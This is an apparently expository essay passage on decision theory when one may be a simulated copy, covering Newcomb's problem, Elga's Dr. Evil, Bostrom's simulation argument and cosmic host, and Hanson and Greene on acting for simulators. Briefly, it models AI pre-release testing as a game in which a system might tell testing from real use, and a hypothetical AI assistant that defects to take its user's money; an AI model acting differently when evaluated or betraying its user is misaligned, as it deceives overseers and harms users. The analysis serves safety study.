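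Suppose for now that the copy wants the real solver to end up with as much money as possible. Neal sets out what the real solver receives in each case:

| | Solver is real, box is full | Solver is real, box is empty | Solver is the copy, real solver takes one box | Solver is the copy, real solver takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

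If the solver is real, taking both boxes gains $1,000 whatever the copy did. If the solver is the copy, taking one box gains the real solver $1,000,000 whatever the real solver does. Neither act is better in every column, so the two-boxer's argument from dominance fails. Let p be the solver's credence, or degree of belief, that they are the copy. The expected gain from taking one box is

p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000,

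which is positive when p is greater than 1/1001. With p at one half the gain is $499,500, and with p at only 1% it is still $9,010. For other sums, the threshold is the small prize divided by the total of the two prizes. If the small prize is a tenth of the large one, p must be greater than 1/11.

EDT also recommends taking one box here, but with a near-perfect predictor it gives a gain of about $999,000, twice the CDT figure. Neal explains that CDT counts the effect of only one decision, although two people are deciding. If the solver and the copy both take one box instead of two, their decisions together are worth 2 × $499,500.

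Some readers suspect that this argument relies on backward causation. A forum post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, answers by listing the events in order. The predictor scans the solver, runs the copy, sees what the copy does and fills the boxes before the real solver chooses. Of the two choices, only the copy's affects the prediction. A commenter adds that people are often unsure of their place in the world in less dramatic ways, such as knowing that they descend from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

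The post applies the same reasoning to counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the solver for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the solver $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the solver would have handed over the $100. A CDT solver who is certain of being real refuses, because the coin has already landed tails. But if the predictor makes its forecast by asking a simulated copy of the solver for the money, a solver who hears the request may be that copy. If the solver assigns a credence of one half to each possibility, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $499,950.

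### Does accurate prediction need a copy?

Aaronson argues that predicting whether someone takes one box or two is as hard as predicting everything else about them. He imagines a solver whose mind wanders from the predictor to a patronising summer camp counsellor and some confiscated candy bars. The solver counts the letters in three of the words that came to mind, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To forecast that choice, the predictor would have to reproduce the solver's memories and train of thought. Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behaviour, so on his view such a predictor contains another instance of the solver.

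Neal reaches a similar conclusion without the definition. He argues that to be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to predict even solvers whose choice depends on whether a particular memory surfaces, or whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Statistics about other people wouldn't be enough for that. In a world that obeyed classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure a brain to any precision. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether a coarser one would make the same choice as the original. Neal suspects that for some people it often wouldn't. A program on an ordinary digital computer is much easier to copy exactly.

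These arguments show only that a predictor needs something like a copy to forecast people who decide on a whim, and not everyone does. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that if his argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a solver knew it and accepted it. If nearly everyone decides in a similarly predictable way, a predictor with a questionnaire could be right nearly all the time. A solver who made up their mind years ago and has told all their friends is easy to predict, so they have little reason to think that anyone copied them.

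The argument that one might be the simulation also requires the simulation to have experiences. Neal assumes functionalism, the theory that a system has a mind if it works in the right way, whatever it is made of. On that theory, a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. People who reject functionalism can say that the simulation experiences nothing, so anyone who has experiences knows they are not the simulation. Neal thinks people who hold this view should treat the simulation like any other statistical forecast and take both boxes.

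If Neal is right about what near-perfect prediction requires, the argument weakens the case for EDT. One-boxing is most attractive when the predictor almost never errs, and CDT would also recommend it in those cases.

### What the copy wants

The predictor will presumably switch the copy off soon after it chooses, so the copy can't spend the money. If copies care only about themselves, a solver should decide as if they were not a copy, since nothing they do as a copy will benefit them. CDT then recommends taking both boxes again.

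Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the copy has almost the same thoughts as the real solver and is never sure that it isn't the real solver. He adds that everybody changes from minute to minute, so a person who didn't care about someone almost exactly like them would have no reason to care about their own future self. Aaronson simply assumes that the solver's goal is to maximise the real person's earnings, and *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that this assumption may be where the theory fails.

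One-boxing is still better unless the solver, if it is the copy, would be almost indifferent to the real solver's winnings. Suppose the copy values each dollar that goes to the real solver at w dollars of its own. For a solver with a credence of one half in being the copy, one-boxing is better if w × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means w is above 0.001.

Another forum post, *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, describes a game in which each player cares only about the money they themselves will receive, and not at all about their copies. A player can press "sim" or "not sim". If the original player presses "sim", a computer creates 1,000 copies, each of which faces what looks like the same choice. The original gets $10 for "sim" and $9 for "not sim", while a copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim".

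CDT recommends "sim" because it pays a dollar more whether the player is the original or a copy. But all the players reason alike. If they press "sim", there are 1,001 of them, and a player who gives each of these positions equal credence can expect about $2.01. If they press "not sim", the computer makes no copies, so the player must be the original and will get $9. A selfish EDT player therefore prefers "not sim". Pressing it is evidence that the player is the original, but it costs the original a dollar. A commenter compares this choice to destroying the evidence for global warming in order to lower everyone's estimate of the danger. Uncertainty about being a copy makes CDT and EDT disagree here, although it makes them agree in Newcomb's problem.

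### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

A solver who knows that the predictor has made one copy might naturally give a credence of one half to being the original and one half to being the copy. The best-known defence of this even split is the philosopher Adam Elga's 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In Elga's thought experiment, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate does what would amount to surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends misleading messages.

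Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think himself as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. This follows from a principle of indifference, on which two predicaments deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. Without the restriction to one world, people would have to think themselves as likely to be a brain in a vat, in some quite different world, as to be who they seem to be, which Elga calls absurd.

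Elga defends the principle with the case of a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. Al and the duplicate then wake up in indistinguishable states. Let a be the credence that Al should have in being Al.

1. Al has learned nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should still be 10%.
2. The researchers made the duplicate in either case, so finding out who he is would tell him nothing about the coin. His credence in being Al with the coin heads is therefore 0.1 × a, and his credence in being the duplicate with the coin tails is 0.9 × (1 − a).
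3. Suppose he learns that one of these two combinations is true. Elga holds that his credence in heads should again be 10%.
4. That requires 0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.1, which is true only if a is one half.

Elga supports the third step with a variant in which only one of the two men wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers put the duplicate in a coma, and if it lands tails, they put Al in one. Whoever wakes up knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. Elga says this man has no new evidence about the coin, because however the coin landed, someone was going to wake up in exactly this state.

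The argument can be accused of circularity here. A man who trusts his memories enough to be 80% confident that he is Al would treat waking up as evidence for heads. On learning that one of the two combinations is true, he would, by the same formula, raise his credence in heads to about 31%. Elga replies that knowing about the duplication should destroy this trust in his memories. That knowledge plainly should weaken his trust, but saying that it should lower his confidence that he is Al to one half assumes the principle.

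In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles confuse risk, where one knows the odds, with uncertainty, where one doesn't. A person who knows only that an urn contains black and white balls has no grounds for thinking that half are black, and Dr. Evil may have no better grounds for a credence of one half. Weatherson also argues that indifference principles tend to become incoherent in paradoxical situations. With infinitely many duplicates, for instance, equal credences can't add up to 1.

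Elga himself is uneasy that his view could make the fate of the Earth depend on who can make the most brains in vats. Dr. Evil could have protected himself beforehand by filling his battlestation with hundreds of them, each in the same state of mind as him and each to be tortured if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he shouldn't surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

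Most of these objections barely weaken the argument for one-boxing, which requires only that the solver's credence in being the simulation exceed 1/1001. Someone who is 80% confident of being the real solver should still take one box. Weatherson's distinction between risk and uncertainty is a more serious objection, because a solver who thinks the evidence supports no particular credence can't calculate the expected gain.

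The two arguments also rely on opposite motives. Dr. Evil surrenders because he fears for himself, whether he is the original or the duplicate. Neal's copy cares about the real solver's money. If Dr. Evil likewise cared only about the original's plans, he would not surrender, because surrendering would ruin those plans if he were the original and do nothing for them if he were the duplicate.

### Matching the best advance policy

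The method extends to real predictors, which are fallible. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor who is right 75% of the time as one that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random, and if it lands tails, the predictor runs a copy of the solver and fills the box according to the copy's choice. Elga's principle determines how to divide credence between being the solver and being the copy if the coin landed tails, but not how likely tails is for someone now facing the boxes.

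Philosophers have two main answers, developed for a puzzle about a sleeper who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss. Halfers keep the credence in tails at one half, so the solver's credence in being the copy is a quarter. Thirders give equal credence to the three positions the solver might be in, so the credence in being the copy is a third. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff on either view, by $249,250 for halfers and $332,667 for thirders.

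The difference between thirders and halfers matters with weaker predictors. Suppose the predictor runs a copy with probability x and otherwise guesses, so that its accuracy is (1 + x)/2. Thirders have credence x/(1 + x) in being the copy, which is above 1/1001 when x is above 0.001, so they take one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, exactly the threshold for EDT. Halfers have credence x/2 and need an accuracy of about 0.501. If the accuracy is between those figures, a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes, although someone choosing a policy in advance would prefer to take one.

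Thirding and CDT don't always lead to the best policy, however. Neal considers a predictor that runs three imperfect copies and goes by the majority. The solver then has a one in four chance of being real. If every version of the solver takes one box with probability p, a copy's choice changes the majority only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The gain from one-boxing is

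0.75 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 0.25 × $1,000.

The gain is zero when p is about 0.99983, so a solver who randomises at that rate has no reason to change. Randomising at that rate is also the best policy to adopt in advance, since it earns eight cents more than always taking one box. But at p = 0 the gain is −$250. A solver who expects the other copies to take both boxes knows that one vote can't change the majority, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, and the real solver leaves with $1,000.

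Cooper and colleagues prove a general result that explains this. When the observer's response varies smoothly with the solver's policy, CDT with suitable self-locating beliefs accepts a policy exactly when the slope of the solver's expected payoff is zero or negative in the direction of every available act. The best advance policy always passes this test, but worse ones can too, because the slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip in the payoff. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma between similar twins, the three policies that pass are never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. Of all possible policies, cooperating about 88% of the time is the best and cooperating about 36% of the time is the worst.

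Cooper and colleagues' method doesn't require the predictor to run any copies of the solver. It gives the solver some credence in being anything that depends on its policy, and more credence the stronger the dependence. The resulting beliefs can be strange. Suppose, for example, that twins in a prisoner's dilemma reason alike but wear shoes of different colours. Each can look down and see which twin they are, but to match the best policy, a CDT solver may still have to give some credence to being the other twin. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. Their method shows what a CDT solver would have to believe, but that isn't evidence that the belief is true.

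The method also has a limit. Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, so its response jumps between someone certain to take one box, who finds the box full, and someone 99.9% likely to, who finds it empty. If problems can contain such jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will make the best advance policy acceptable to CDT in every case. Cooper and colleagues call a theory reasonable if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

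### When the million is visible

In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the solver can see the million, and both CDT and EDT ordinarily recommend taking both boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if the solver would see the million and still leave the extra $1,000 behind. To check this by simulation, the predictor has to show a full box to a simulated copy of the solver, so the million the solver sees may be part of the simulation.

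The probability that the solver is the copy depends on what the solver is disposed to do. Let r be the probability that the solver takes one box on seeing the million. The copy always sees a full box, while the real solver sees one with probability r. If the solver gives each position credence in proportion to how often it occurs, as thirders do, the credence in being the copy is 1/(1 + r). For a committed one-boxer this is one half, and taking one box is worth $499,000 more than taking both. For a committed two-boxer it is 1, because an accurate predictor never leaves a real two-boxer the million. A CDT solver about to take both boxes should therefore conclude that they are the copy and take only one.

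FDT reaches the same verdict for a different reason. An FDT solver treats the choice as determining both the act and the prediction, while the CDT solver thinks it determines only one of them, without knowing which. The CDT reasoning also works only because the predictor deceives the copy, which sees money that isn't there. If the problem stipulates that the solver knows the million is real, or if the predictor used school records instead of a simulation, a CDT solver takes both boxes as before.

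### Paying to simulate another player

Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule, but someone who runs simulations may have their own interests and may have to give up something for each simulation. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some payoff for an accurate simulation of the other before acting. They have AI programs in mind, because anyone with a program's source code can run it.

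In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share. Bobble could instead have told the AI to defect and take the whole $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI first, and she will then trust it only if the simulation cooperates. These are the gains in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

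| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the option to simulate, Bobble is too likely to defect for Alice to trust it, so she walks away and neither gains anything. That can still happen when simulation is available, but there is now a better equilibrium, in which both sides randomise:

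1. Let d be the probability that the AI defects. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected. Simulating and trusting blindly are equally good for her when 100d = 7, so d is 7%.
2. Let t be the probability that Alice trusts the AI blindly. Cooperating earns Bobble $25,000 and defecting earns it $150,000 × t. These are equal when t is one sixth, so Alice simulates five times out of six.
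3. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because the AI would then always cooperate and she would be wasting $7,000. A lower price for simulating makes the AI defect less often, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more often, because her rate depends only on what keeps the AI from preferring to defect. At a price of $1,000, the AI would defect only 1% of the time.

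Kovařík and colleagues describe Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker as variants of this game in which the predictor doesn't act strategically. The driver always reads the hitchhiker's face, whereas Alice sometimes saves money by not simulating the AI. Their trust game also assumes that the AI can't find out whether it is in a simulation, or can't act on what it finds.

They prove that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulation takes few enough resources, then simulation makes both players better off in at least one equilibrium. In other games, simulation can do harm. Suppose two people are considering starting a business together, and one of them would protect their share of the profits with a password. If the other can simulate that person choosing the password, they can steal the money. Foreseeing this, the first person refuses, and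 both miss out on the profits.

The ability to simulate can even hurt the player who has it. In another of their games, the simulated player has one option that is better for them whatever the other player does. Without simulation, the simulator can count on that choice and earns 2, while the simulated player earns 1. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the simulated player picks the other option, because the simulator will see it and adjust. In that equilibrium, the simulated player earns 2 and the simulator earns 1.

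Both players can also watch a simulation of their own game before they act. In recursive joint simulation, the simulated players may first have watched another simulation, and so on, until by chance a level runs no further simulation. Suppose that, however many earlier results the players have seen, the probability that they are in a simulation is q, and that they care only about the real outcome. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives 0, and defecting alone gives 2. If everyone cooperates until they see a defection and defects from then on, a player who defects first gets 2 if the game is real but 0 if it is a simulation, because the real players will then both defect. Defecting is therefore worth 2(1 − q) on average and cooperating is worth 1, so cooperation is stable if q is at least one half. The calculation is the same for a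 repeated game that continues with probability q after each round, although here the players play only one real game.

Similar models apply to developers' pre-release tests of AI systems. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a system and then decides whether to release another. A test is useful only if behaviour in the test is informative about behaviour in real use, and a formal model makes it easier to check whether a safety argument depends on that assumption. In their simplest case, where the system can't tell testing from real use, testing has a good chance of exposing a system with bad aims and limits the harm done by one that passes. They present these models as illustrations and warn that the results may not hold in reality.

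## Acting for simulators who may be watching

Someone who wonders whether the whole world is a simulation doesn't know whether anyone is running it or what they would like to see, whereas an AI system being tested has a real evaluator who wants something fairly definite. The possibility of simulators can still affect a choice if they would respond to how people behave.

### The simulation argument

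The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to take the possibility seriously. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), Bostrom considers "ancestor simulations", in which a technologically mature civilisation recreates its own history in enough detail for the people inside to be conscious. Such a civilisation could run enormous numbers of them. Bostrom argues that at least one of these claims is therefore true:

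1. Almost no civilisations at humanity's level survive long enough to reach that stage.
2. Almost none of those that reach it want to run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

If the first two claims are false, people in simulations far outnumber everyone else. Someone who can't tell which group they belong to should then think they are probably in a simulation, by much the same reasoning Elga applied to Dr. Evil. Bostrom suggests dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three claims, which puts the chance of living in a simulation at about a third.

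### Hanson's advice

An early draft of Bostrom's paper prompted the economist Robin Hanson to ask how people should act if they might be living in a simulation. In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), he recommends weighting each possible world by its probability. If p is the solver's credence in being simulated, an act is worth (1 − p) times its value in a real world plus p times its value in a simulated one. By "should", Hanson means what would satisfy common preferences, such as living longer, avoiding pain and being well thought of.

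Hanson guesses what simulators want by looking at why people make simulations and stories now. Some future simulations will serve research, but perhaps the vast majority will be entertainment. Most will also leave things out, because full detail takes a lot of computation. Hanson imagines a simulation of a single building for a single night, which lets one future guest attend a party at the turn of the millennium. If the guest wanders into the city, the computer may erase the other partygoers and create people in the street instead. A partygoer who knew this and wanted to survive would keep the guest entertained and indoors, and would see no point in saving for retirement.

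Nobody knows anything so specific about their own world. Hanson claims that the possible simulations push decisions in the same direction on average. Each piece of advice rests on a different guess about the simulators.

| Advice | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Live more for today | Few simulations run through the whole of human history |
| Care less about distant people | Simulators fill the background with crude or recycled characters, who matter less |
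| Make the world look likely to become rich | Simulators prefer worlds like their own past, which produced rich descendants |
| Seek out pivotal events and keep them going | Simulators care most about turning points and may stop when one is over |
| Be entertaining | Simulators want drama |
| Keep famous people happy and interested in you | Simulators play the parts of the famous and quit when they are bored |
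| Be praiseworthy | Simulators like to reward and punish people on moral grounds |

The recommendations can conflict. Hanson's list of entertaining qualities includes being violent and outrageous, which a moral simulator would presumably punish. A moral simulator's tastes are also hard to guess, though Hanson doubts that anyone willing to play God would put much emphasis on humility.

The advice also holds only if all else is equal, so it changes few decisions unless p is high. Suppose saving for retirement means giving up something worth 6 now for something worth 10 later. If 90% of simulated worlds end before the saver retires, the expected value of saving is 10 × (1 − 0.9p). When p is one third, that is 7, so saving is still the better choice. Saving becomes the worse choice only when p is above about 0.44.

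The case for caring less about others is even weaker. Bostrom points out that simulations of a single mind would have to outnumber ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one for most simulated people to live in them. Simulations of a party with 100 guests would still have to outnumber ancestor simulations by about a billion to one. Bostrom also doubts that a simulated character could behave exactly like a human being without having any experiences.

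Leading a dramatic life adds little to the original argument that one is simulated. Suppose a celebrity and a janitor each give a 40% chance to a future with many simulations. If such a future contains a thousand simulated janitors for every real one, the janitor's credence in being simulated is 39.96%. If it contains a million simulated celebrities for every real one, the celebrity's is 39.99996%.

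Hanson advises people who may be in a simulation to be entertaining. His simulators, like an overseer, mostly respond to what they see. If someone is in a simulation, entertaining the simulators would cause them to keep it running, so a CDT solver can follow the advice as readily as an EDT solver can. The difficulty is knowing whether the simulators exist and how they score behavior.

### Rewards from the level below

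Bostrom has a more general suggestion about the moral simulator. People in a simulation might build simulations of their own, so there could be many levels of reality, resting on a "basement" level that nobody simulates. The reasoning then goes:

1. No civilisation can be sure that it is in the basement.
2. Each must therefore allow for simulators who will reward or punish it, perhaps on moral grounds and perhaps in an afterlife.
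3. Even the civilisation that really is in the basement thus has a reason to behave well.
4. Everyone else can work this out, which makes them more confident that their own simulators behave well, and gives them a further reason to do the same.

Bostrom calls this a "virtuous circle" and thinks it might produce an ethical rule that everyone has a selfish reason to obey.

This circular reasoning only works if civilisations start with some expectation of reward. Let q be the probability that simulators, if they exist, reward good behaviour. If a civilisation has a credence of one third that it is simulated, loses 1 unit of value by behaving well and would gain 30 from a reward, good behaviour is worthwhile when (1/3) × q × 30 is more than 1, or q is above 0.1. If rewarding others is part of behaving well, civilisations that expect q to be high will provide rewards and make their expectation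 correct. Those that expect q to be near zero won't provide rewards, so their expectation will be correct too. The taxi passenger and driver had the same problem, since almost any expected tip could become the right one to give.

In the same paper, Bostrom says the practical implications of living in a simulation are "not all that radical", because studying the world in the ordinary way is still the best guide to how the simulators set it up.

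### When a performance spoils the simulation

A simulator doing research may want to know how people behave when nobody is prompting them. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2018) describes simulators who want to know what caused the First World War. They would run history many times with slightly different starting conditions and look for patterns. If the people inside discovered the simulation and changed their behaviour, their history would no longer be a guide to the simulators' own, and the simulators might shut the simulation down. Futurism, reporting on Greene's newspaper article *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2019), compares this to a patient in a clinical trial finding out whether their pill is a placebo.

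Trying to please simulators who want to see natural behaviour can defeat itself. A person who gives to charity to impress them leaves them with a false record of how generous people are. Deciding to act naturally doesn't solve the problem, because the person would have to work out what they would have done without thinking about the simulators, and then do it for the simulators' sake. A simulator who looks only at behaviour might accept a perfect imitation, but one who reads the person's reasons would not. The person is then like Elster's insomniac, who stays awake by trying to sleep.

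Performing for simulators spoils their research only when it is prompted by something the unsimulated world lacks, such as a real discovery that the world is simulated. People in the unsimulated world can read Hanson's essay too, and if some of them start performing for simulators who don't exist, an accurate simulation of their history has to include performers. Hanson accepts that simulators might end a world in which too many people became confident that it was simulated. But if many people in the simulators' own past said this was likely, a similar number should be harmless, and too few might even be a problem. Greene likewise sees no special danger in philosophical speculation, since it would also go on in the unsimulated world.

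Greene therefore warns against experiments that look for signs of a simulation, such as the search in high-energy cosmic rays that a group of physicists proposed in 2012. Greene compares this to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. Finding nothing would be only weak evidence against a simulation, because a good simulation could hide the signs, and finding something might lead the simulators to end the world.

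Simulators might also object to people running simulations of their own, which would use up the simulators' computing power. Greene gives the example of Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate millions of versions of her past life. To save computing power, the program terminates any version in which the simulated Margaret decides to run such a program. Before running hers, Margaret realises that she may be one of the simulated Margarets.

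| | Margaret is real | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program | 1 | −1 |
| Don't run it | 0 | 0 |

The real Margaret and her simulations have the same reasons, so they will probably make the same choice. If Margaret runs the program, that is strong evidence that the real one did too, and so that she is one of the millions of copies. Under EDT, she therefore shouldn't run it. Settling on a choice is harder under CDT, because the surer she is that she will run the program, the more likely it is that running it will kill her, while being surer that she won't makes it more likely that she is real and could run it safely. The two acts look equally good only when her credence in being simulated is one half. The traveller in Death in Damascus has the same problem, except that here the prediction and the punishment both come from a program that Margaret wrote.

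### Would the simulators mind?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks these worries underestimate the simulators. In *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), he replies to Greene's newspaper article with three arguments.

- Simulators could react to a discovery only if something was monitoring the world for them. Anything able to monitor a whole planet would also read the newspapers, so it would know about an experiment years ahead and could fake the result.
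- Simulators would be running thousands or millions of worlds, and ours is unlikely to be the first to think of such a test. They would have fixed the problem by now instead of losing every world that reached the same stage.
- Wondering about simulations is probably a normal stage in any civilisation's development, including the simulators' own. A faithful simulation can no more leave it out than it can leave out science or religion.

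The third argument supports Greene's exemption for philosophy, and the first weakens Greene's case for banning experiments. Greene doubts that simulators would repair a research simulation instead of ending it, because changing its physics or its people's psychology would make the data irrelevant. But an experiment in unsimulated reality would find no sign of a simulation, so faking that result would bring the simulated history closer to the real one.

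Alexander assumes that simulators watch closely, but they may not. One reader who had run hundreds of thousands of simulations as a graduate student recalled scrapping most of them, and imagined a simulator who checks the results only after the run has finished. Such a simulator would be too late to fake an experiment or to notice a performance while it was going on. Alexander takes more seriously the risk that simulations within simulations would use too much computing power. He expects people to have superintelligent advisers by the time they need to decide about that.

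Other philosophers have answered Greene by questioning what the simulators want to know. If simulations are stacked several levels deep, most simulators are themselves simulated. With an unsimulated basement and two simulated levels above it, a simulated civilisation has a 50% chance that its simulators live in the basement. Simulators who suspect that they are simulated would be very interested in what happens when people discover they are in a simulation, and might shut down worlds whose inhabitants never investigate. A rule against any action that might end the world would then forbid both running the experiment and refusing to run it.

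### Observers who want opposite things

This objection began as a reply to Pascal's wager. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could argue the same way. If one god rewards Christians and another only Muslims, the wager gives no reason to prefer either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* lists this many-gods objection among the classic challenges to the argument.

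One response is that a person should still believe in some god, since believers at least have a chance of the reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* gives two replies. Infinite happiness might come from something other than a god, such as a pleasure machine that works whatever people believe. Or, as the philosopher Michael Martin suggested, a "perverse master" might punish those who wager for him and reward those who don't.

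Infinite rewards make the objection especially strong. A 50% chance of infinite happiness and a 1% chance of it have the same infinite expected value, so it makes no difference that one god is much more likely than another. With finite rewards, the probabilities matter. Suppose a performance costs the solver $10 in time and trouble. There is a probability p that a simulator exists who would reward the performance with benefits worth $1,000,000, and a probability q that one exists who would punish it by taking away the same amount. The expected gain is (p − q) × $1,000,000 − $10.

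| Chance of a simulator who rewards it | Chance of a simulator who punishes it | Expected gain from performing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | −$10 |
| 1.01% | 1% | $90 |
| 1% | 1.01% | −$110 |

Suppose performing costs $10, and the reward and punishment are each worth $1,000,000. If the two simulators are equally likely, the expected reward and punishment cancel, and performing loses $10 on average. Performing becomes worthwhile if the chance of a rewarding simulator exceeds the chance of a punishing one by more than one in 100,000. If the reward and punishment were each worth only $1,000, the difference would have to be more than one percentage point. The size of the punishment matters as much as its probability. If both chances are 1% and the reward is $1,000,000 but the punishment is $1,020,000, performing loses $210 on average.

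No one can estimate the tastes of unknown simulators to within one part in 100,000. People who treat the chances of pleasing and displeasing them as equal can ignore the simulators, but having no idea which chance is larger isn't the same as knowing that they are equal. Weatherson made this objection to Elga, and it is stronger here because the stakes magnify every error.

Hanson and Greene both give reasons for thinking one kind of simulator more likely, but they disagree about which kind. Hanson expects most simulations to be entertainment, which favours a lively performance. Greene assumes that research simulations are at least as likely, because a researcher needs many runs while someone who wants to experience the First World War needs only one or a few. Greene also denies that the case against experiments is a version of Pascal's wager, since it uses finite losses and a specific hypothesis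 based on how programmers work now. This answers the objection about infinite rewards, but Greene still needs evidence that simulators who would punish a discovery are more likely than those who would welcome it.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom later extended the idea from simulators to any beings powerful enough to set the rules. In a draft paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he defines the cosmic host as the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be simulators, civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent AI systems or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because one could exist in so many ways. For instance, we might be in a simulation, or the universe might be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

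The host may care about places it doesn't control. It could still influence the people there by modeling how they behave and basing what it does elsewhere on the result, if they care about what happens elsewhere and take this into account. One member of the host may also want people to act in a certain way only because a second member will model them and treat the first differently depending on what it concludes. The people must then consider what the first member wants the second to believe about them.

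Bostrom suggests that the host may have norms, either because advanced civilisations come to share the same values or because they find ways to cooperate. People would have a selfish reason to follow these norms if the host's treatment of them depended on it. Bostrom also gives three possible moral reasons:

- Morality may partly consist of such norms.
- People may owe the host some deference even if it doesn't. A passenger who shares a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open should respect their wishes, even if the passenger is strong enough to shut it.
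- The host's members know far more than humans do, so their moral opinions may be more reliable.

Bostrom concludes that humanity should design any superintelligence it builds to be a "good cosmic citizen", one that is cooperative, modest and respectful of the host's norms. The host may want humanity to build one, because a superintelligence would be better at working out the norms and acting on them. In that case, the host would probably dislike delays that made humanity much more likely never to succeed. It might welcome a pause to make the system safer, if the pause didn't carry that risk.

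People who comply only because they have calculated that it benefits them might lose by doing so. Bostrom warns that the host may examine how people reach a decision as well as what they decide, and adds that "Game theory may be morally suspect." William James similarly thought God would enjoy turning away people who believed out of calculation. A later civilisation that knew more about its situation might also find that it had nothing to gain from the host, and would then comply only if it cared about doing right.

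A 2026 critique breaks Bostrom's case into five assumptions, each dependent on the earlier ones. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable way. Some must be able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos. Those preferences must give humans a moral or selfish reason to follow them, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Even if each assumption were 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold would be only about a third.

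Coordination is difficult because norms, at least on Earth, usually grow out of repeated dealings, and messages between distant stars can take thousands of years. Civilisations that met might be able to check each other's conduct only where their territories touched. Those that never met would have to model one another, which works only if they reason in similar ways. If one civilisation were strong enough to impose its rules easily, the result would be domination rather than a norm. Humans might still be wise to obey, but they would have less moral reason to. Many advanced civilisations might also take no part, because they prefer to hide, stay small or leave others alone. The host would then represent only a fraction of them, and its preferences would have less moral authority.

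Bostrom concedes that humans know little about what the norms require, and expects a superintelligence to do better. The critique gives reason to doubt that intelligence would be enough. Whether a host exists is partly an empirical question, and answering it may require astronomical evidence that reasoning cannot replace. In the meantime, Bostrom suggests imagining how a disinterested observer would see human disputes, and saving resources until people can learn the host's views. But waiting is also a choice the host might judge. Bostrom allows that the host may care a great deal about what people decide now, especially if the decision determines whether their descendants will be willing to follow its norms.

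## Observers who can never be met

Some members of Bostrom's cosmic host might be so far away that no signal could ever pass between them and humanity. A solver couldn't impress such an observer, and the observer couldn't send a reward. Each could only infer what the other was probably like and would probably do. CDT gives the solver no reason to take such an observer into account, because neither can causally affect the other. EDT and FDT can give a reason if their decisions are connected in some other way.

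### A double in the mirror

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He reaches out and touches flesh instead of glass, because the universe is symmetrical and he is facing his double. The universe is also deterministic, so the two always move alike. If Leslie kills a bird by throwing a stone, his double kills one on the other side.

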